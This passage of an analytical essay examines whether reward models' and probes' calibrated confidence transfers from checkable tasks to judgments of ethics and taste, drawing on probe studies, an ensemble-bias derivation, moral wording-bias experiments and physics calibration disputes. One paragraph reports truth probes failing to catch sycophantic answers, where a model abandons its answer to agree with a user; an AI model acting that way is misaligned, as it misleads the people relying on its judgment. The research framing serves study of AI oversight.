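| The same, plus a linear probe | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Calibration reward | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

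On unfamiliar datasets, the calibration reward more than halved expected calibration error compared with ordinary training, and the model ranked right and wrong answers almost as well as on the training task. This is good evidence that some of what the model learned was general. But its calibration error was still seven times as high as on the training task. Damani and colleagues say that calibration error outside the training domain is often high in absolute terms, and that the model may still give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

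The difference between the last two columns and the ECE columns matters for judgments that can't be checked. If a signal still ranks verdicts well in a new domain but its numbers are too high or too low, a simple adjustment fitted on a few marked verdicts from that domain can often correct them. Eulogies have no such verdicts. The ranking also sometimes got worse in new domains. When the calibration-reward model was trained on mathematics, its AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.60 on five unfamiliar datasets, and its ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.25.

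The linear probe is the closest parallel to the Meta study, and it transferred badly. Its ECE rose from 0.10 on the training task to 0.38 elsewhere. Meta's probes held up better on JudgeBench, possibly because they were trained on several subjects and this probe on only one kind of question. That explanation would fit the argument from many domains, but the two studies also used different models, layers and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

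Damani and colleagues suggest that their method generalises because the model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number. Their prompt for the main experiment asks the model to look for doubtful steps, ambiguities in the question and alternative approaches that would lead to another answer. A judge comparing two eulogies could do the same, by noticing that it had not considered what the family would find painful. When the researchers told the trained model to skip the analysis, its ECE on the unfamiliar datasets rose from 0.21 to 0.26, which is still far better than 0.46. Most of the benefit therefore came from the reward, which needs an answer key, and every dataset in the study has one. On mathematics, the analyses also tended to be generic and often ignored the specific steps of the solution, unless the model had first learned from examples written by a stronger model.

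### Why transfer of skill is not transfer of calibration

Ability seems to carry over between checkable and open-ended tasks, and a developer might take this as a sign that calibration will too. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied this transfer of ability in *Where and What to Reward*, using reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B-Base, another small model. Earlier comparisons had changed both the training questions and the source of the reward. This study kept the optimiser and the number of prompts (5,000) fixed. The prompts came from mathematics, mixed subjects or chat, and the reward came from a checker given the correct answer or a learned reward model that was not.

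| Training | Competition mathematics, % right | Python programming, % right | AlpacaEval 2, % wins | Arena-Hard, % wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics prompts, checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

(AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are benchmarks of open-ended conversation, on which a judge model compares each answer with a rival's.)

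Training on chat improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may encode aspects of correctness and reasoning quality. If so, judging prose and judging proofs have something in common, which mildly supports premise 4. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Training on mathematics helped conversation, but the resulting model won about half as often on AlpacaEval 2 as the one trained on chat. The result held for an 8-billion-parameter model and for three different reward models. The developer of an uncertainty signal needs this weaker transfer, from tasks with answer keys to tasks without them.

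The study measured the quality of the answers but not the models' confidence, and calibration can get worse even as accuracy improves. Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time in some domain with an average confidence of 70%, and after training it is right 70% of the time with an average confidence of 90%. Its overconfidence has doubled from 10 percentage points to 20.

Damani and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics raised their model's accuracy on five unfamiliar datasets from 47.8% to 52.5%, so some skill transferred. But its expected calibration error (ECE) on those datasets rose from 0.45 to 0.49, which means its calibration got slightly worse. In the Meta study, the judges were more accurate on RewardBench than on the probes' training data, so the probes' confidence was too low rather than too high. A developer who knows that a model has become better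 at judging eulogies therefore still does not know whether a confidence of 0.9 is too high or too low.

Scores for open-ended skill also depend on the judge. Yin and colleagues used Qwen2-72B for the main results and checked them with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The chat-trained model won 61% of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons according to Qwen2 and 22% according to Gemini. Both judges ranked the trained models in the same order, so the finding about skill holds. But a calibration test needs the actual rate at which verdicts are right. A confidence of 60% in a win would look almost exact against Qwen2 and about 40 points too high against Gemini.

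## The argument that errors differ in kind between domains

A reward model can misjudge a proof because its training data included few similar proofs, and misjudge a eulogy because the people who labelled that data liked long ones. An uncertainty signal may catch the first mistake and miss the second. This possibility casts doubt on premise 4, which holds that errors in uncheckable judgments come from the same sources as errors on checkable tasks, in similar proportions.

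### Where a reward model's errors come from

Reward models go wrong for at least five reasons.

| Source of error | Example | Does ensemble spread show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | The model has seen few villanelles | Usually, because the members fill the gap differently |
| Random label noise | A tired rater clicks the wrong answer | Partly, if the members train on different samples of the labels |
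| Shared bias in raters | Most raters favour the longer answer | No |
| Mis-specified question | Raters pick the more convincing business plan, but the developer wants the more profitable one | No |
| Wording effects | A judge model's verdict changes when the prompt asks which answer is worse instead of which is better | Not if every member gets the same wording |

In mathematics, a proof or a known answer settles the label, which leaves little room for shared bias among raters. Most reward-model errors there probably come from too little data, since reward models do much worse on unfamiliar problems. Code is similar, except that a test suite stands in for what the user wanted. A function can pass every test and still be too slow to use, so a mis-specified question matters more than in mathematics. Instructions can also affect calibration. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*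 found that a model told to hunt for bugs was better calibrated than one told to review.

In ethics, only other human opinions can correct the labels, so a bias that most people share goes uncorrected. There is also direct evidence that wording changes models' moral verdicts. In aesthetics, the nearest evidence is Zhang and colleagues' finding that raters often disagree over length and format. That finding doesn't measure shared bias, because if nearly all raters preferred longer answers, they would agree.

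Strategy labels probably have two problems. Good ones are scarce because outcomes arrive late, and raters who can't see the outcome have to judge how convincing a plan sounds instead of whether it works. Models may do something similar, since *Asking Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that their confidence partly reflects how plausible an answer looks and where it came from. For strategy and aesthetics, this ranking of causes is an inference from how people produce the labels. Measuring a bias that raters share would require a standard that doesn't depend on them.

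### Why ensemble spread misses a shared bias

Let *t* be the score an answer deserves under the standard the developer has chosen. Suppose each member *i* of an ensemble gives the score

$$s_i = t + b + e_i$$

where *b* is a bias common to all members and *e*ᵢ is independent noise with a standard deviation of *σ*. The ensemble's average score is *t* + *b* + *ē*, where *ē* is the average noise. Subtracting that average from one member's score gives

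$$s_i - \bar{s} = e_i - \bar{e}.$$

Both *t* and *b* have cancelled. The spread depends only on the noise and would be the same if *b* were zero or a thousand. The typical error of the average score (its root mean square) does depend on *b*. With *M* members it is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{M}}.$$

| Common bias *b* | Noise *σ* | Typical error, 5 members | Typical error, 20 members | Spread |
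|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.07 | about 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.60 | about 0.2 |

Suppose the first row describes mathematics and the second describes eulogies. A developer who ignores bias would divide the spread by the square root of five and expect an error of 0.09. This is nearly right for mathematics, but for eulogies the true error is almost seven times as large, and adding fifteen more members barely reduces it.

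A bias does harm when it favours some answers over others. One that raised every score by 0.6 would do none, since reward models learn from the gap between two answers and developers use the scores to compare them. Suppose a short eulogy deserves a score of 1.3 and a long one 1.0, and the raters' preference for length adds 0.6 to the long one. The ensemble then scores the short eulogy at about 1.3 and the long one at about 1.6. If the noise is normally distributed, the average of five members with *σ* = 0.2 will rank the long eulogy first about 99 times in 100.

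The derivation assumes that the members share the whole bias. That is plausible when they differ only in their random starting points, because they learned from the same raters and usually from the same language model. If the developer trained each member on a different group of raters, biases that differ between groups would show up as spread, but a bias common to all the groups would stay hidden. The derivation also assumes that the noise is the same size everywhere. If the raters' worst biases happened to concern unfamiliar kinds of answer, the larger spread there would still give some warning.

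Repeated sampling from a single judge can also miss errors, because a judge that makes the same mistake on every run looks certain. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, sampled 30 answers per trivia question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. They trained probes to recognise each pattern from the model's hidden states. Depending on the model, the probes' AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time.

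Another result from the same study favours transfer. When the researchers used a probe to choose among the 30 answers, accuracy rose by as much as 30 to 40 points on some types of question, including those where the model usually made the same mistake but sometimes answered correctly. Hidden states can therefore contain information about a repeated mistake that sampling would miss. But the researchers had fitted the probe using an answer key for the same task.

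### Two families of confidence

*Confidence is Not Universal*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested whether a language model that learns to state calibrated confidence on some tasks stays calibrated on others. The researchers found that tasks fell into two families, those that depend mainly on reasoning and those in which the model retrieves or copies information.

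Confidence training on some reasoning tasks carried over to other reasoning tasks. Calibration often improved, while accuracy held steady or rose. The models also began to check their own answers and to vary the length of their reasoning with their confidence. Training on retrieval and copying tasks carried over to other tasks of that kind but not to reasoning tasks. Training across the two kinds of task made both calibration and accuracy worse.

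The researchers' explanation is that confidence means something different in each family. They split uncertainty into two parts: reasoning uncertainty, about whether the steps are sound, and evidence localization uncertainty, about whether the model has found the right information. A model reading a company's accounts might be sure of its arithmetic but unsure whether it took the right figure. With this split, ordinary fine-tuning on examples was enough for confidence to carry over between the families.

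The transfer within each family supports the developer who hopes to rely on a validated signal. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) had earlier found the same for reasoning in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*. They trained models on confidence scores alone, and calibration and accuracy improved on school mathematics and on reasoning tasks outside the training data. The failure to transfer between families is serious evidence for the sceptic, because researchers can mark the answers in both. A developer who had validated stated confidence on mathematics would have been wrong to trust it for looking things up.

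The split supports both sides. It shows that the failure could be fixed and that a suitable description of uncertainty can cover tasks that looked incompatible. But the researchers needed results from both families of tasks to learn that the description had to have two parts. A judge comparing eulogies might be unsure of its reasoning or of a fact about the dead man's life, and the two parts might cover those doubts. It might also be unsure what his family would find fitting, which is neither kind of uncertainty. A developer would need eulogy comparisons with verdicts marked right or wrong to find out whether such judgments need a third part.

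### Probes for correctness across tasks

If a model had a single internal marker for being right, a probe fitted on one task should work on others. Orgad and colleagues tested this with four small language models and ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, common-sense puzzles and film reviews. Most probes scored above 0.5 on datasets they had not seen. But a simple measure based on the output scores the model gave the words of its answer did about as well. Probes beat this measure mainly when the new task needed similar skills to the one they were fitted on, as with two sets of factual questions.

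Even these results overstate how well the probes would work in practice. The researchers counted an AUROC of 0.2 as 0.8 because a reversed signal still carries information. This makes sense for studying what a model encodes, but a developer without an answer key can't tell that a signal is reversed, and would most trust the verdicts most likely to be wrong.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result with seven datasets and three other models. Probes trained on any one of three sets of general-knowledge questions worked on the other two, but probes for biology and mathematics did not transfer well. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) also found that the directions for different tasks were nearly perpendicular.

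Azizian and colleagues then fitted one probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, the test that most closely matches the developer's position. It did substantially worse than a probe fitted on the seventh dataset, and a more complex network with sixteen sub-probes was no better. They also tried to limit the probe to accepting at most 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task. The plain probe accepted 34% on average, but in the worst fifth of cases it accepted at least 69%. A conservative method built for several tasks brought the average down to 9%, but it also accepted only 24% of the right answers, compared with 52% for the plain probe.

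The best evidence against this argument comes from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026). They fitted probes on the hidden states of Llama 3.3 70B for five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical statements. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the other four. So a probe fitted on facts such as the boiling point of water could also pick out good conduct, such as "I told the jury the correct information". This is a direct sign that some ethical and factual judgments share a representation.

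The ethical statements, however, described behaviour that people generally recognise as right or wrong, so the test left out the contested cases where a developer most needs a signal. The same probes also failed almost completely to detect sycophantic answers (AUROC about 0.55), in which the model dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Value judgments may produce many such errors, because the person asking often has a view and nothing else settles the question.

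Ying and colleagues also found that a single probe fitted on all the kinds of data worked on all of them. They conclude that models contain general directions for truth alongside specific ones, and that a probe fitted on a single domain may fail to find the general one. This seems to conflict with Azizian and colleagues' result, but they trained on six datasets and tested on a seventh, while Ying and colleagues included every domain in the training data. A developer can't include eulogies in the training data without verdicts on them that are marked right or wrong.

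The two studies also measured different things. Most probes in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* classify statements the researchers supplied, while Azizian and colleagues' probes predict whether the model's own answer is right. The second task is closer to measuring a judge's uncertainty about its own verdict.

Good performance on the source task does not show which probe will transfer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes fitted on simple factual statements were nearly perfect from the network's fourth layer onwards. When the researchers added "not" to the statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked true and false statements almost exactly backwards, while probes from the middle layers ranked them well. A developer who tested only on the original statements would have had no reason to prefer the middle layers.

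Transfer can also fail because a probe has learned little more than the wording of its training statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) fitted a classifier to the wording of statements alone, without access to a model. After training on statements that one number is larger than another, it got every statement with "smaller" wrong. A published probe on a 13-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 0.07 on the same transfer, so it may have learned little more than wording. The probe for a 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.55, far above what wording alone predicts but still about chance.

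A probe can also fail within a single subject. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested truth probes across different kinds of medical questions. Changing the register, meaning how formal or technical the language is, did little harm. Switching from one set of exam questions to another did more damage than switching medical specialty.

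These results are evidence against a universal marker that developers can find on one task and use on every other. They are weaker evidence that value judgments are special, because probes also failed when moved from one set of medical questions to another. Unlike with value judgments, though, developers can repair a probe for medical questions with a few hundred marked answers.

### Changing the problems within mathematics

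Process reward models, which score the steps of a solution, show how much a signal can deteriorate when only the problems change. The standard of correctness stays the same, so disagreement over what counts as right can't explain a failure.

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* separates two causes. Let *r* be the predicted chance that a partial solution will end in a correct answer. Let *q*₁ be the true chance if the language model that produced the training data finishes the solution, and *q*₂ the true chance if the model now in use finishes it. Then

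$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2).$$

The first bracket is the reward model's own error. To isolate it, the researchers trained a reward model on visual mathematics problems but held back one set of geometry problems. The model's errors centred on zero on familiar problems but were substantially larger on the geometry problems. The second bracket is the effect of switching language models. When a weaker model finished the solutions, the predictions were too high, and more so on an unfamiliar benchmark.

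A standard reward model in the study had an expected calibration error of 0.15 on MathVista and 0.32 on MathVision, two visual mathematics benchmarks. The researchers reduced these errors to 0.11 and 0.21, partly by giving more weight to the ensemble members with lower scores. This worked because they had answer keys and could see that the scores were too high.

Difficulty alone can reverse the direction of the error. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge's confidence was slightly too low across its full training set but too high on hard problems, where it gave a mean probability of 0.28 and only 17% of the answers were right. The researchers had corrected the scores with a slope and an offset fitted to answers of mixed difficulty, which did not suit problems with so few right answers. *Know What You Don't Know* similarly found that simple corrections usually failed on recent problems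 from AIME, an American mathematics competition. A correction that used the question's category and the step's position held up better.

The calibration of other confidence signals also varies with the task. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that the probabilities models assign to their answers were much worse calibrated on multi-step reasoning than on factual questions. *BAS* (2026) reports that large models' stated confidence was almost perfectly calibrated on multiple-choice medical questions but far too high on harder tasks, such as questions about specific facts the models lacked. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* found that even models that are about equally accurate can differ greatly in overconfidence, depending on whether they rely on, for example, partly degraded memory or evidence in the prompt.

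A supporter of transfer could fairly reply that the mathematical evidence shows only errors of familiar types. Unfamiliar problems, hard problems and a change of language model have measurable effects, and corrections that take the context into account reduce those effects. The evidence shows that the proportions of different errors shift within a single subject, as in the example where accuracy at 90% confidence fell to 62%, but not that ethical or aesthetic errors are of another kind.

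### Systematic error in moral judgment

Language models' answers to moral dilemmas depend on how the question is asked, which is evidence of a different kind of error. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on twenty dilemmas over 1.35 million trials. Each dilemma offers a choice between keeping to a moral rule and, for the greater good, breaking it or harming someone.

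Suppose a model is asked whether it approves of pushing a man off a footbridge to save five people, and it answers "no" 90% of the time. Asked whether it opposes pushing him, it also answers "no" 90% of the time. It therefore endorses pushing in 10% of its answers to the first question and 90% of its answers to the second. The average is 50%, so the model has no overall leaning, and the 80-point difference measures the effect of the response format. A developer who repeatedly asked only the first question would conclude that the model is 90% confident that pushing is wrong, while one who asked only the second would conclude that it is 90% confident that pushing is right.

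The largest gap in the study was 91 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning switched off. By also varying the order in which "yes" and "no" appeared, Huang traced 70 of those points to a bias towards the word "no" and 21 to a bias towards the option printed last. Other models had a bias that this check can't detect. GPT-5.6 Luna, without reasoning, had a gap of only 8 points, which could have been chance. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, it tended strongly to affirm whatever the question proposed, scoring 0.42 out of a maximum of 1.

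Every configuration of every model showed at least one such effect. Newer models were not reliably better, although Claude Opus 5 had only small effects at its highest reasoning setting. For the uncertainty signal, the format corresponds to *b* in the derivation above. It pushes every sample in the same direction, so it increases apparent confidence without adding to the spread.

The study covered only moral dilemmas, so it doesn't show that wording matters more in ethics than in mathematics. In mathematics, though, an answer key would expose a wording effect, and a developer could correct for it. Huang also had models write their decisions in free text, which a second model then classified. These decisions largely matched the models' numerical ratings of each option, with a median correlation of 0.87, so some of the models' moral leanings seem stable once the format no longer interferes.

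Human raters may share errors that no change of format would remove. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection shaped people's values without regard to whether those values were true. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you have lost your reason for holding it. Debunkers say evolution shaped our moral beliefs much as the pill produced this one. Joyce argues that the capacity for moral judgment evolved to promote cooperation, which explains people's values without appeal to moral truths. Sharon Street argues that knowing moral truths would not have helped our ancestors reproduce,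 so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our values matched them.

Joyce's and Street's arguments target moral values as a whole, while local versions target only particular values, such as the wish for retribution, egoism or the preference for our own species. Local versions matter more for a reward model, because they imply that its errors will cluster in certain subjects. If a debunking argument against species preference is right, raters who disagree about many things could still agree in undervaluing animals, and a reward model trained on their choices would be confidently wrong about experiments on pigs.

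Like the pill, the arguments remove a reason to think that *b* is small, but they don't show that it is large or give it a value. Dale and Saad stress that the arguments are very controversial. Some critics argue that the reasoning should be rejected because it would also undermine many other beliefs. Dale and Saad consider global arguments the least plausible, because it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up a large share of one's beliefs. They also point out that human values could be slightly wrong and still lead to tolerable outcomes.

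### Whether these count as errors

The claim that moral and aesthetic errors differ in kind assumes a standard, because an error is a departure from one. In the derivation, *t* is the score an answer deserves, and *b* is the raters' shared error. If the standard is the majority vote of the same raters, *b* is zero by definition. Their shared taste for long eulogies is then part of what makes a eulogy good, and they cannot be undervaluing pigs, because their vote determines how much pigs matter.

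This reply preserves much of the transfer premise for a developer who only wants to predict votes. The remaining errors come mostly from too little data and random noise, which ensemble spread can at least partly detect. The model can still introduce biases that its raters don't share, and the developer can look for these by polling. But users may take the signal to mean more than a forecast of votes.

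If the standard is considered judgment, shared bias counts as error again. Raters who would stop favouring the longer eulogy after reading both slowly have made a mistake by their own standards. On this view, a bias that debunkers describe is also an error if people would give it up after reflecting on where it came from, but not otherwise.

The evolutionary argument has the most force against moral realists. Street responds to it by adopting constructivism, on which different evolutionary histories would have produced different attitudes and so different moral facts. Dale and Saad compare this with etiquette, where nobody worries that our beliefs about table manners fail to track the truth, because our attitudes settle what good manners are.

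Wording effects are harder to explain away. If a model endorses pushing the man under one phrasing and rejects it under an equivalent one, at least one answer is wrong by any standard that gives the question a single answer. A person with no view might honestly answer "no" both when asked if they approve and when asked if they oppose, so two "no" answers are not always a contradiction. But 90% confidence in each answer would still misreport that person's state of mind.

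## The same inference made about instruments and human judges

Scientists also test new instruments on known cases before trusting them on unknown ones, and they have argued for decades about when that trust is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives the example of a new spectrometer, which splits light by wavelength. Physicists check it on hydrogen, whose spectral lines they already know. If the instrument reproduces those lines, they have more reason to trust its results for an unfamiliar substance. If it fails, they have good reason to doubt all its results.

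Few people would object to this, since light from hydrogen is the same kind of thing as light from the unfamiliar substance. The argument is harder to defend when nobody has ever observed the unknown signal.

### Weber's gravitational waves

General relativity predicts that accelerating masses give off gravitational waves, which should make a large object vibrate very slightly. *Doing Much About Nothing* (Allan Franklin, 2004) describes the first attempts to detect these waves. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed that a massive aluminium bar was picking up about seven pulses a day from gravitational waves, over a thousand times more than calculations of cosmic events allowed. Other groups built their own detectors, and six experiments found nothing.

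The sociologist Harry Collins studied the dispute as it happened and called the problem he saw in it the experimenters' regress. Physicists need a good detector to find out whether detectable waves reach the Earth. But a good detector is one that gives the right result, and physicists can't know the right result until they know whether such waves reach the Earth.

Weber's critics tried to settle the dispute by calibration. They fed pulses of known energy into their bars, and their detectors registered them. Weber admitted that his own detectors were twenty times less efficient at picking up such pulses. Collins replied in *Changing Order* (1985) that calibration assumes a "near identity of effect" between the substitute signal and the unknown one. People usually take this assumption for granted, but they can dispute it in a controversy. One researcher argued that a pulse at one end of a bar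 is not equivalent to a wave acting on the whole bar, so he tried to calibrate his detector with the gravity of a small rotating bar instead. Collins notes that Weber could have rejected this substitute too, because the pull of a nearby rotating mass is a different effect from a wave that has crossed space. He thinks Weber weakened his case by accepting calibration at all.

On Collins's account, the dispute ended around 1975 because physicists began to interpret ambiguous results the same way. A null result could mean that there were no waves or that the experimenter lacked skill. Collins credits Richard Garwin with the first unambiguous published denial of Weber's claim, which seemed to prompt similar ones from others. Collins has since protested that he never accused Weber's critics of irrationality. His evidence includes interviews in which physicists said they judged rival experiments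 partly by reputation, personality and the prestige of the university. Tim Elmo Feiten, in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, objects that this does not show that they lacked scientific criteria, only that they also used other criteria.

Franklin answers that physicists did examine whether the calibration pulses resembled real gravitational waves. Weber argued that real waves produced longer pulses than the calibration did, and that his own method of analysis was better at finding long pulses. His critics therefore ran his method on their data, and it found neither waves nor calibration pulses. Ronald Drever, one of the critics, tested his detector with pulses of many shapes and lengths. It was less sensitive to long ones, so he searched his data for those and found none. Meanwhile, problems emerged in Weber's own analysis. He admitted a programming error that had produced false coincidences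 between his two detectors, and he had also reported coincidences between recordings made four hours apart.

Drever said in 1974 that each negative experiment had a different loophole, so together the experiments closed most of the loopholes. He still thought it possible, though difficult, to reconcile all the results. The encyclopedia's entry, which Franklin co-wrote, concludes that the physicists reached a reasoned judgment without following any formal rule.

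Franklin makes the stronger historical case, but he concedes part of Collins's point. He writes that Weber's failure to detect the calibration pulses would ordinarily have been decisive, but was not here because the apparatus and the phenomenon were both new. Physicists had to argue separately that the pulses resembled the waves.

For a reward model, mathematics problems serve as the calibration pulses. If the uncertainty signal works well on them, that supports trusting it on eulogies only as far as someone can defend the claim that errors on eulogies affect the signal in the same way. The dispute also suggests how to defend that claim. Weber's critics identified a specific way the real signal might differ from the pulses and looked for it in their real data, using the method that favoured Weber. A developer could likewise ask whether polished prose misleads the judge more often on eulogies,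 and look for signs of that in the eulogy verdicts.

The analogy fails because the link between the two signals is better understood for gravitational-wave bars than for reward models. Franklin remarks in a footnote that one might argue "a force is a force", meaning that a bar responds to a push whatever causes it. Physicists could also use general relativity to predict roughly how a wave would move a bar, though they still argued about details such as the length of the pulse. Nobody has a comparable theory of how misjudging a eulogy affects a reward model's confidence. Ensemble spread also doesn't respond to all errors alike, since it reacts to scarce data but not to a bias that all the members share.

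Physicists also eventually got a check on the unknown signal itself. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-wave Observatory (LIGO), which first detected gravitational waves in 2015, still calibrates with substitutes: its staff push the detectors' mirrors to imitate a wave and see whether the analysis recovers it. But in 2017 telescopes also saw light from a collision of two neutron stars whose gravitational waves the detectors had recorded. *Independent Evidence in Multi-messenger Astrophysics* (Elder, 2024) argues that independent lines of evidence about a single source help astrophysicists study things they cannot experiment on. A second judge model would not provide such independent evidence about a eulogy if it had learned from similar raters. The family's opinion a month later might, if the developer's standard is what the family thinks on reflection.

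### A substitute that convinced physicists

Calibration worked much better in the case of the 17-keV neutrino. In 1985 John Simpson reported that about 3% of the decays of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, released an unexpectedly heavy neutrino, with a mass of 17 keV in the energy units physicists use. Such a particle would leave a small kink in the energy spectrum of the electrons that the decays also release. Several groups found no kink, and defenders replied that the groups' data corrections could have hidden it.

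A group at the California Institute of Technology covered a tenth of its detector with thin aluminium foil, which slowed some of the electrons and produced an artificial kink. The instrument detected it clearly. But this kink resembled the effect of a neutrino emitted in 2.5% of decays, and by then the claimed effect had shrunk to under 1%, so Franklin thinks one might still wonder whether the apparatus was sensitive enough.

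A group at Argonne National Laboratory did better by mixing a trace of carbon-14 into its source of sulphur-35. The physicists analysed the data as if the carbon were absent, then estimated how much contamination would explain the misfit. They got 1.4%, with an uncertainty of 0.1 percentage points, close to the 1.34% from a separate measurement of the carbon. When they analysed pure sulphur-35 the same way, they found no heavy neutrino. This result, a very precise experiment in Tokyo, and problems in the best positive results persuaded physicists that the particle did not exist.

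The Argonne test was convincing because theory predicted the exact shape of the unknown signal, and because the carbon produced a smoother distortion than a heavy neutrino would, which made it harder to detect. An instrument that detected the carbon would very probably have detected a heavy neutrino too. A developer could try to copy this by validating the uncertainty signal on checkable mistakes, such as well-written wrong answers to science questions, that are at least as hard to notice as the mistakes feared in judging eulogies. But this requires ranking the mistakes by how hard they are to notice, and a developer cannot do that for eulogies without knowing which verdicts are mistakes.

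Physicists sometimes defend an observation by pointing to a pattern in the results. The encyclopedia's example is Galileo, whose primitive telescope showed spots of light near Jupiter. The telescope might have created false spots, but probably not ones that seemed to go through eclipses and satisfied Kepler's third law, which relates the size of an orbit to the time it takes. An orderly pattern in a reward model's moral verdicts would be weaker evidence, because a model that always preferred the longer eulogy would also produce one. Galileo's spots fitted a law that astronomers had established for other bodies, whereas the preference for length comes from the model's own mistake.

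### The extrapolator's circle

Toxicologists test chemicals on rats because they cannot give people suspected poisons, and then have to decide what the results mean for people. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), calls the problem with this the extrapolator's circle. To trust the rat results, scientists have to know that rats resemble people in the respects that matter, but if they knew enough about how the chemical works in people to establish this, they would not need the rats. *Models and mechanisms* adds that an account of extrapolation must explain how it can succeed even when the animal and the person differ in ways that affect the result.

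Steel's solution, which he calls comparative process tracing, depends on partial knowledge of the mechanism. Scientists first work out, stage by stage, how the chemical produces its effect in the animal. They then compare the animal with people only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. They can skip many early stages because any early difference that matters will also show up at a later stage.

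One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that grows on peanuts and maize. It causes liver cancer in rats, but mice resist it. In all three species, liver enzymes turn the poison into a reactive compound that can damage DNA. Mice have another enzyme that disposes of this compound very efficiently, and people resemble rats more than mice at that step. Scientists could therefore choose rats over mice as the guide to human risk without first measuring how much cancer aflatoxin causes in people. This avoids the circularity because the similarity they need to show is much narrower than the effect they want to predict.

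Sean Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, applies Steel's work to research on large language models, where he thinks many disputes are about the limits of extrapolation. With Steel's method, a reward-model developer can learn something about transfer to eulogies without an answer key for them. It might be enough to know how the uncertainty signal arises on mathematics and to compare the one or two stages where eulogies are most likely to differ. In the earlier example of sound and misled verdicts, that would be the stage that makes a verdict misled. The method avoids the two-worlds argument only by using evidence beyond the scores and by assuming that the account of the mechanism is right.

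That assumption is much better supported in toxicology, where researchers can measure an enzyme in samples of human liver and see what it does to the poison. We have no comparably complete account of how a reward model produces a confidence of 0.9. The shortcut also fails for the error that most worries sceptics, a bias that all the raters share. Steel can skip the early stages because differences there show up later, but a shared bias enters at the start, in the labels, and looks the same as good judgment at the last stage anyone can observe. Only a comparison with the right verdict would reveal it, and the developer doesn't have that verdict.

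Physicists who study black holes have proposed a different way around this problem. They cannot measure Hawking radiation, the faint glow expected from black holes, so they look for the equivalent effect in laboratory systems that obey similar equations. *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge* (2019) argues that such experiments can provide evidence about real black holes if researchers obtain the effect in several different types of system and combine the results with universality arguments, which give physical reasons to think that the effect does not depend on what the system is made of. According to the paper, the only plausible charge of circularity is that this reasoning uses induction to support an inductive rule, which should bother only someone who rejects induction altogether.

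This resembles the case for validating an uncertainty signal on many checkable domains, where successes in mathematics, coding and chemistry correspond to the different laboratory systems. That case still lacks the counterpart of a universality argument, some reason why the link between confidence and error should not depend on the subject. An internal marker for being right could provide that reason if researchers showed that models have one and use it for judgments of taste. Probe studies so far support this for some subjects and contradict it for others.

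### Moral experts and weather forecasters

People without training in meteorology can check whether a weather forecaster is reliable by noting the days on which she gave a 70% chance of rain and counting how many were wet. Sarah McGrath argues in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008) that there is no comparable check for contested moral questions, because any test of who is getting the answers right is itself controversial.

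Michael Cholbi, in *Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem* (2007), reaches a similar conclusion from the point of view of someone seeking advice. He argues that anyone who knows enough to tell whether a moral expert's advice on a hard case is correct does not need the expert. He also considers a weaker requirement, that an expert's advice be well justified but not necessarily correct, and concludes that non-experts still could not identify the experts because they would have to recognise a good justification. His argument does not depend on whether moral experts exist.

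Perhaps the best reply is that people can check much of what makes moral advice good without settling the moral question. Peter Singer's *Moral Experts* (1972) argues that moral philosophers have some advantages over other people because they are trained in argument, understand moral concepts, and have time to think and gather facts. Others can assess much of this. For example, a doctor with no views on ethics can notice if a hospital's ethics adviser misstates a survival rate or contradicts herself within a paragraph. But philosophers with all of these advantages still disagree about abortion and eating meat, so if these questions have right answers, some of the philosophers must be making mistakes that these checks miss.

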